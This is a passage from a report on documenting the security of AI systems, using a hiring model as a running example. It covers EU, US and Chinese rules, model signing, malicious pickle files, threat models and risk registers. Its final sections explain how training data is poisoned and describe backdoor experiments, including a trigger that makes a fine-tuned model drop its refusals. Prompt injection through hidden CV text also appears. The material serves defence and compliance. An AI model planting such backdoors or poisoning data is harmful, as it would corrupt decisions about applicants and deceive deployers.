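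Article 13 requires providers to give deployers a separate document, the instructions for use. It must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. If the hiring model's defences work on plain text but fail on scanned CVs, employers should learn this from the instructions, because they have no general right to see the technical file.

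For employment systems, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, so the file may go unread outside the company before release. An authority might first open it years later, after something has gone wrong.

### How the Spanish guide fills the gap

The Spanish agency wrote its guide with companies taking part in a pilot scheme for the Act, and revised it on 10 December 2025. It is not legally binding. It does, however, turn the five words of 2(h) into a sequence of tasks for the provider:

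1. List everyone who takes part in designing, developing and using the system, with the permissions each person needs.
2. List the assets, especially the tools, data, processes and the model itself.
3. Identify the weaknesses of each asset.
4. Build a threat model that connects people, assets and weaknesses to the harm that could follow for someone's health, property or rights.
5. For each connection, record who carries out the work, who answers for it, who must be consulted and who must be informed.
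6. Choose security controls, and review regularly whether they work.

For the hiring model, one line of the result might read: "Recruiter; monthly feedback; no check on unusual ratings; good applicants ranked low; data engineer carries out the check, head of product answers for it." An authority could do more with this than with "access controls", because it identifies a weakness the company has yet to fix and the person who should fix it.

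AESIA adds three threats that Article 15(5) doesn't name. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from physical signs such as response times or power use. Supply chain attacks come in through software, hardware or other components the provider obtained elsewhere. Denial-of-service attacks, which include the energy-latency attacks described earlier, overload the system. The agency warns that its list is not complete.

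Who is responsible for which security measures depends on how the provider delivers the system. If an employer installed the model on its own servers, the employer would have to protect the installation, and the provider would have to supply instructions for doing so. When a provider runs the model as an online service, the agency assigns all the measures to the provider. The hiring company sells access through an API, so it could not omit measures from its file by claiming that security is the customer's job.

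The guide uses two worked examples, a system that grants aid automatically and one that monitors attendance at work. In the attendance example, the fictional provider scans for weaknesses at every release and whenever it adds training data, reviews its security quarterly, and pays for an external audit every year. A company that followed this schedule and retrained monthly would run at least twelve scans a year.

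Like NIST's taxonomy, the guide leaves out general cybersecurity. It also predates the 2026 amendments to the Act, and the agency said it would update the guide once the EU had adopted them.

### The missing standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows one can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

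So far the AI Act has a harmonised standard for quality management, but it concerns how a provider organises its work and does little to help providers meet Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

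The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was released for comment in May 2026, with an enquiry ending on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. A companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, had an enquiry period of 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cover of the cybersecurity draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. A company that has used it should therefore cite it as "prEN 18282, draft of May 2026" and should not claim that using the draft gives it any presumption of compliance.

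The draft is still a useful outline for a record. Its clause on documentation covers the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. Its clause on testing includes the criteria for passing and the tester's assumptions about what the attacker knows. Annex IV mentions neither. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure but must justify the choice in the technical documentation.

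The first published edition may have known faults. Under a fast-track procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies skip the formal vote if a draft's enquiry is positive, and leave the comments for the next version. A provider could follow the first edition and repeat a mistake reviewers had already pointed out, so the record should include the edition number.

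Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness from the bodies that write these standards.

Until the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard, the second half of point 7 requires providers to describe in detail the solutions they adopted to meet Article 15 and to list any other standards or specifications they applied. The hiring company could cite the ETSI standard here and note which provisions it followed.

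Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions in that law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, but generally not stand-alone online services, so the hiring company probably cannot comply this way.

### When the high-risk duties begin

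The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and many older guides still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the hiring model;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under Annex I.

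Commentators give different dates for the amendment because it passed through several stages. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. According to the Official Journal, the regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July. For a compliance file, 8 July 2026 is the date to cite.

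The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the new date. This matters for the hiring company because its model changes every month. The Act's recitals treat a significant change much like a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. Routine retraining on feedback might therefore preserve the exemption, but switching to a new base model would probably end it. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should keep a dated description of the system's design from before 2 December 2027, or it will struggle to prove that nothing significant has changed. If the company designed the system for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

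In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. She is mostly right about security documentation, because the amendment leaves Article 15 and the list in Annex IV unchanged. The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies provide the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to slightly larger ones. Companies that choose it must use a form that the Commission has to create. Point 2(h) is already short, and the form could shorten it further, so a small provider would be wise to keep its threat model and test reports as attachments.

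### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to produce technical documentation for authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Annex XI sets the minimum for the technical documentation, which covers the model's architecture, training process, computing power and energy use, and the type, provenance and curation of its data. The basic list does not mention attackers. The closest entry concerns measures to detect unsuitable data sources,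 where a developer could describe its checks for poisoning.

Annex XII sets the minimum information that downstream companies must receive. The hiring company would learn what inputs the model accepts, how to integrate it and, in general terms, where its data came from. Nothing in the Annex specifically entitles it to the results of a backdoor test. But Article 53 also requires enough information for downstream companies to understand the model's limits and meet their own obligations under the Act. The hiring company could argue that it cannot document its defences against model poisoning unless it knows what the base model's developer checked. The argument seems sound, but it is harder to win because the Annex doesn't mention security.

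Developers can meet both sets of requirements with the Model Documentation Form, a template in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Each entry is marked for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body), national authorities or downstream companies. The form follows the annexes closely, so it doesn't cover attacks either.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers must test these models adversarially and document the tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Annex XI requires them to describe the adversarial testing, but not the security of the weights.

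The Code fills this gap for developers that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and calls for two documents:

- A Safety and Security Framework describes how the developer manages systemic risk across its models, including its security goals. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.
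- A Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model. The developer gives it to the AI Office when it releases the model, with the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

A developer that has signed this chapter of the Code must produce a Model Report if its model carries systemic risk. A developer that hasn't signed must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying with Article 55. Signing does not by itself establish compliance, since the recitals to Regulation 2026/1744 describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity.

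The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the amendment did not change this date. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

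### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators.

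SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If one stops following a security practice in its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas a developer that adopts NIST's framework voluntarily can drop part of it without breaking any law. Developers could respond to SB 53 by promising less, so someone comparing successive versions of a framework should look for commitments that have become vaguer.

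SB 53 does little to protect people whose data is in a training set. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model could leak thousands of CVs without coming close to either threshold.

AB 2013, also in force since 1 January 2026, has no size threshold. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system, which can include fine-tuning. An applicant could learn from the summary that a model was trained on personal data, but not whether anybody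 had tested it for leaks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended version will take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Those that already publish a framework for California should be able to reuse most of it, although New York has its own rules on reporting incidents.

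In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state laws like these. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also called for a federal statute to override them. An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. If a developer cites "federal pre-emption" as its reason for no longer publishing a summary or framework, a reader can ask which act or ruling it means.

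### China's numerical tests

In China, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules have applied since August 2023. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set out what companies must test. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced it in November 2025.

The 2024 document sets pass marks, which NIST declined to do. Staff had to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. They also needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to pass.

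These figures are easy to check, but "security" in these rules mostly refers to content. Many of the 31 listed risks are harms such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass every test and still reveal its training data to an attacker who words a query carefully. The Chinese rules show that a government can require numbers in a security file, but they give little guidance on what number to set for leakage.

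### Which duties bind the hiring company

The hiring company is a provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. It must have the full Annex IV file and the instructions for use from 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for systems already on the market applies. Because another company made the base model, a national authority, not the AI Office, will normally supervise the hiring company.

Fine-tuning does not make it the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on that role if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the base model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

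6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If each of the 200,000 applications has about 1,000 tokens, one pass through them takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The company would have to repeat the exercise about 25,000 times to reach the threshold.

By the same estimate, the base model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. That passes the rough test for a general-purpose model, but it is about one-fourteenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and even further below the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The model's developer must therefore produce the Article 53 documents. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence, it does not need to produce the Annex XI and XII documentation, but it must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary. Being open-weight is not enough to qualify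 for this exemption, because some licences let anyone download the weights but restrict how they use them.

| Written duty | Hiring company | Base model's developer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: Annex IV file and instructions for use | Yes | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: written agreement between provider and supplier | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: Annex XI and XII documentation | No | Yes, unless the licence is free and open-source | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
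| AI Act: copyright policy and public training summary | No | Yes | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Code of Practice: Safety and Security Model Report | No | No, unless the Commission designates the model and the developer has signed | 2 August 2025 for the underlying Article 55 duties |
| California AB 2013: training data summary | Probably, if it sells in California | Yes, if Californians can use the model | 1 January 2026 |
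| California SB 53 | No | Not for this model | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not for this model | 1 January 2027 |
| China's security assessment | Not for a service sold only outside mainland China | Only if it offers a covered public service there | 15 August 2023 |

Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, and the amendment allows fines for breaches. The agreement could be hard to get, because a developer whose model has been downloaded a million times will not negotiate with every small company that uses it. The provider should at least record what it asked for, when, and what answer it received.

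Whether AB 2013 applies is uncertain for another reason. The hiring model can generate text, but the company might limit the API to returning a ranking and argue that it does not sell generative AI. If the law applies, the company may have to update its summary whenever retraining materially changes how the model performs.

Employers can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Mills notes that this happens to deployers who put their own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modify it. A recruitment agency that resold the hiring model under its own name would need an Annex IV file, but the hiring company would hold most of the facts for it.

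Until December 2027, no AI-specific law in the table requires the hiring company to document its defences against attack. But data protection law already applies to the applications, and employers can demand a security file by contract at any time.

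## Listing what must be protected, from whom, and where it came from

An employer who asks the hiring company for a security file first needs to know what the company has to protect, so the file should open by listing each asset, where it came from and who might attack it.

### The inventory

| Asset | At the hiring company | Why it belongs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200,000 applications and each month's feedback | It contains personal data, and anyone who can change it can change the model |
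| Test data | Applications held back from training | If it gets into the training set, a bad model can score well |
| Weights | The current version and every old one | A thief can run them without the company's limits |
| Prompts | The hidden ranking instructions | One edit can reorder every applicant |
| Logs | Submitted CVs and their rankings | They hold a second copy of people's personal data |
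| Retrieval store (a database the model searches while answering) | Employers' job descriptions | Text planted there reaches the model |
| Keys and passwords | API keys, cloud accounts, the key for signing releases | A thief could pose as a customer or as the company |
| Inherited components | The base model, and any outside datasets and software | Their faults become the company's faults |

Logs are easy to overlook. If employers submit 50,000 CVs a month and the company deletes nothing, within five months the logs will hold more applications than the original training set.

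To look for gaps, the author can sort the list under the four headings used in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the platform (operating system and software), the model, and the data. If a heading has nothing under it, the author has probably missed something.

Kressel and colleagues also advise owners to treat a model as sensitive once it has learned from sensitive information. The hiring company should therefore restrict access to the weights as tightly as access to the applications. An engineer who copies the weights to a laptop to fix a bug may also be copying applicants' data.

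Inherited components are the hardest to list. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, though download numbers had almost no relationship to how much the cards covered. Developers often train a model on the outputs of an older one, but the cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. The hiring company may therefore be unable to trace its base model's ancestry, and should write "unknown" where it can't.

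### Appel's tenth section

The security section that Appel proposes would be the model card's tenth. It has five parts:

1. Risk analysis: how sensitive the data is, how widely the developer will deploy the model, how many people will have access and at what level, and what an attacker could gain.
2. Training and evaluation data: where it came from, and whether the developer cleaned it or trained the model on examples of attacks.
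3. Model security: protections applied to the model itself, such as inspecting it for tampering, and whether it carries a watermark to identify it.
4. Mitigations against theft and inference: how many queries a user may send in a given time, whether anyone analyses users' behaviour, and ordinary protections such as logins and secure storage.
5. Security testing: whether anyone has tested the model's security, and the results.

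She also adds four questions to the datasheet: whether the dataset's purpose makes it a more likely target, whether its creators took measures against attacks when processing it, whether there is a list of known attacks on it, and whether it will receive security updates. The question about known attacks is probably the most useful to a buyer, because datasheets otherwise have no obvious place to disclose that someone has tampered with the data.

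The proposal would improve most model cards, but a developer could follow it and still tell a buyer very little. Under security testing, the hiring company could write "A contractor tested the model in March and found no serious problems." Appel asks for results but does not specify any measurements, so this answer can leave out the number of attempts and the success rate. She asks which protections the developer applied, but not what risk remains. She notes that companies run models inside larger systems, but her section describes a model, so it has no clear place for the retrieval store or the hidden ranking instructions.

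Appel also warns that the person filling in the card may not have the information and could leave gaps or write something false, and that publishing the answers could help attackers. She has not tested whether the section makes models safer, but suggests an experiment in which researchers attack systems documented with and without it and compare how often the attacks succeed.

Developers may also leave the new section blank. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards, fewer than 20% of which had anything under risks, limitations and biases.

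### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When researchers find a flaw in a component, users can search their lists for it instead of asking every supplier. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

SPDX and CycloneDX are the two widely used formats for software bills of materials, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with partners from other countries. Both formats can describe AI components. CycloneDX, for example, represents a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with its model card attached, and a training dataset as a component of type "data", according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking AI bills of materials automatically.

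CISA's general list allows authors to leave out non-code files, which could include a training set. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled this gap with a voluntary list for AI. It has 50 elements in seven groups: the document, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. For each model, it includes the producer, version, hash and ancestry, and for each dataset, the hash, origin and sensitivity. Unlike Appel's section, the G7 list covers the whole system and has an element for security metrics. It has no element for residual risk.

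CISA wants an author who leaves a field empty to state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The hiring company could apply this rule to the whole record, writing "unknown" for the base model's training data and "withheld" for the supplier that hosts its servers.

CISA also wants a new bill of materials for each version of the software, so the hiring company would need one every month. A script can produce most of it during retraining. An incomplete list can do harm because a customer who searches it for a faulty component and finds nothing will conclude they are safe.

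### What a hash or signature proves

If the hash of the base model that the hiring company downloaded matches the hash the developer published, the company has the file the developer hashed. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash.

A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to an identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard way to do it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The developer's software computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). It lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key that only the developer holds. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. Nvidia has signed every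 model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

The user must also check who signed the model, because an attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key, and the signature will still be valid. IBM therefore instructs users of its Granite models to specify the IBM address that the signature must belong to.

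A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the file was clean at that point. If the hiring company finishes retraining on Monday, an insider swaps the weights on Tuesday, and the company signs the release on Wednesday, every server will verify the insider's version. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If the company had also signed on Monday, it would notice that Wednesday's files did not match.

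Developers can also sign statements about a model, such as what data they used or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement could still be false.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | What the author lists as the model's components | Whether the list is complete and correct |
| Matching hash | The file is the same as the one originally hashed | Who published the hash, and whether the original was clean |
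| Valid signature | The files have not changed since someone with a particular key signed them | Whether they were clean then, and whether someone had stolen the key |
| Signed statement of origin | Who described the data and training process | Whether the description is true |
| Signed test result | Who reported the score, and for which model | Whether the test was any good |

Data needs the same care as weights. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends recording hashes or signatures at several points as data moves through a company. If the hiring company hashes each month's feedback on arrival, again after cleaning, and again just before training, it can narrow down when an unexplained change happened.

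### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as someone opens them. The best-known such format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One instruction can fetch a Python function by name, and another can call it with values from the file. In a legitimate file, these functions assemble the model. A malicious file can instead fetch the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has queried it.

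*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine. If an engineer at the hiring company loaded one on the training server, the attacker could reach all 200,000 applications.

Safer formats such as Safetensors store data without executable instructions. Pickle is still common, however. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure may mean that new projects avoid pickle while many older files remain in use.

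Scanning the files helps, but scanners can flag harmless models and miss malicious ones. The scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues, and people who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Another defence is a restricted loader, which blocks any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch's restricted loader failed to load at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some libraries switch it off for this reason.

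The record should give the format of every model file the company loads and, for any pickle file, explain why no safer version would work. Changing the format does not remove a backdoor from the weights, so the record still needs a separate entry on poisoning.

### A threat model that someone can test

The statement "The model may be vulnerable to attack" is true of every model and no test could disprove it, so readers learn nothing from it about this particular model. Such statements are common. Chae and colleagues give the example "may generate harmful content", which developers often write without describing how they tested the model or when its safeguards fail.

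A useful threat model specifies the attacker, their access, their budget and their goal. For the hiring model, one might read:

> An employer with one ordinary API account knows which base model the company used. The employer can send 50,000 queries in a month and spend $2,000. The employer wants to obtain any past applicant's phone number. The attack succeeds if the model outputs a phone number that appears in the training data and was not in the query.

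A tester could start work from this paragraph, and a reader can dispute it, for example by pointing out that a competitor might open ten accounts. The documentation should state the attacker's budget because few defences hold against someone with unlimited time and money, and a developer who leaves it out can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

The threat depends most on what the attacker can access. Someone who steals the weights is no longer bound by the company's limit of 50,000 queries and can send as many as their own computers can handle, so the documentation needs a separate threat model for this attacker.

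Companies can draw on MITRE ATLAS to describe these attackers. It is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how they do it), with case studies. Since autumn 2025 it has also included a grade for the evidence behind each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, and higher grades cover realistic demonstrations and real incidents. A company with little money for testing could start with techniques that criminals have already used.

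The ATLAS catalogue grows quickly, so a record should cite the release it used. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 "techniques" and 57 case studies. A developer who claims to have "covered 100 ATLAS techniques" could therefore mean nearly all of them or little more than half, depending on whether sub-techniques are counted.

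The case studies can also reveal assets missing from the inventory. The security company Trend Micro contributed one about a model poisoned in a cloud container, a package that holds software and everything it needs to run. If the hiring company's servers fetch the model from a store of such packages, that store belongs in the inventory. The company should also verify the model's signature each time a server loads it, because checking only the original download would miss later tampering.

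ATLAS is a starting point, but its definitions don't cover every attack route. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* reproduces the ATLAS entry on poisoning, which describes attackers who first compromise a supplier or break into the system. An applicant who submits misleading CVs can poison the data without doing either. Attackers may also leave poisoned data behind to keep their hold on a system, according to another ATLAS entry. If the company closes a hijacked recruiter's account, it must therefore also find the ratings that account submitted.

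MITRE (2026) is developing code that lets organisations simulate attacks from ATLAS on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against chatbots. This should make threat models easier to test.

### How a score can hide uncertainty

A risk register is a table that lists each risk with its likelihood and impact, the measures against it, the risk that remains after them, and the person responsible. Many organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. The hiring company might rate both a leaked phone number and a backdoor in the base model 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Both would then score 8, and a manager would reasonably treat them alike.

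But the two likelihoods come from different evidence. The company sent the model 10,000 test queries and saw no leaks, whereas nobody has looked for a backdoor, and its likelihood of 2 is an engineer's guess. If the true likelihood could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the backdoor's score could be from 4 to 20.

Even the tested figure is less certain than it looks. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent tries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 queries:

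3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

At that rate, the employer in the threat model could send 50,000 queries and collect about 15 phone numbers. The real figure could be higher, because an attacker will choose more effective queries than those in a random test. The company should test with at least as many queries as it assumes the attacker can send, or record that it didn't.

Writing the evidence next to each rating avoids most of this problem. The evidence takes more space than a number but shows which risk to investigate next. Here that would be the backdoor, although the scores gave no reason to investigate it first.

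### The entry for the hiring model

With invented figures, the opening entry could contain the inventory above, the threat model for the employer, a second one for a thief with the weights, and the following:

- Base model: name, version and hash; Safetensors format; signature checked against the developer's identity on 3 November 2026 and at every server start.
- Base model's training data and ancestry: unknown. The company asked the developer on 5 November and has had no reply.
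- Bill of materials: CycloneDX file, produced at each monthly release.
- Source of attack cases: MITRE ATLAS, May 2026 release.

| Risk | Likelihood and evidence | Impact | Measure | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer extracts an applicant's phone number | Low: no leaks in 10,000 queries | High: fraud or harassment | Filter on the model's output | Head of engineering | Up to 0.03% of queries like those tested could leak; nobody has tested the full 50,000 |
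| Someone poisons the feedback through a recruiter's account | Medium: two stolen accounts last year; effect on rankings untested | High: good applicants lose interviews | Source recorded for each rating; unusual batches held for review | Data engineer | Slow changes that look like ordinary ratings |
| The base model contains a backdoor | Unknown: no test | High: an outsider could control rankings | Signature check, which cannot detect a backdoor planted before signing | Machine-learning lead | The whole risk; chief executive accepted it until a test in January |
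| An insider or intruder copies the weights | Low: six people have access; no known incident, but no download logs before March | High: unlimited attempts to extract personal data | Encryption, access limits, download logs | Head of infrastructure | Four administrators could still copy them |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV | High: 12 of 200 test CVs rose in the ranking | Medium: one unfair ranking at a time | Invisible text removed before ranking | Head of product | Instructions inside scanned images |

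## Recording the risk that data or models were poisoned

The hiring company's risk register lists the likelihood of a backdoor in the base model as "unknown" because nobody has tested for one. Testing alone can't rule one out, since a poisoned model can behave normally on every ordinary test. The documentation must therefore also cover where the data came from and how many bad records could have got past each check.

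### How poison gets in

Developers of base models collect most of their training text from the web. Many web datasets are only lists of addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain and change what later users download. Attackers can also alter pages on sites that anyone can edit. For example, Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker who edits a page just before then can get the change into the copy before an editor reverses it.

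Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined both methods on ten popular datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, they found that an attacker could often buy enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Well-timed edits could have reached as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

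In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They supplied a patch that lets the most popular download tool check files against hashes. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries say that attackers are already poisoning training data, but they don't describe any particular case.

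An attacker may not need to control a web page to poison the data collected from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public discussion areas, where anyone can add text to somebody else's site, and develops a way to estimate whether planted text would survive web crawling and the developer's filters. A list of reputable websites is therefore weak evidence of clean data if the crawler also collected their comments.

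The hiring company should also record poisoning risks other than a hijacked recruiter's account and a tampered copy of the base model. A supplier could include doctored applications among the 200,000, or a contractor could deliberately mislabel applications. The base model's developer may also have trained it on poisoned data.

### Degraded models and backdoors

NCSC-NZ and its partners distinguish backdoors from two other effects of poisoning. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall performance, and targeted poisoning adds a bias or lowers performance on one category.

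Random bad ratings would make the hiring model worse at ranking everyone, and its overall test score would drop. If an attacker marked down only nurses, the overall score might barely move, but a breakdown by occupation would probably show the damage. A backdoor might not affect the overall score or the breakdown, because the test applications are unlikely to contain the trigger. Stable accuracy after retraining is therefore evidence against general damage, but it is little evidence against targeted attacks or backdoors.

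Triggers can be whole sentences or writing styles as well as odd strings of characters, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes in a survey of attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that people from the same social group may share habits of phrasing, and an attacker could target them by using those habits as a trigger. A backdoor of this kind in a hiring model would look like ordinary discrimination.

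### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

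They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

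A second set of experiments is closer to the hiring company's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor worked, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

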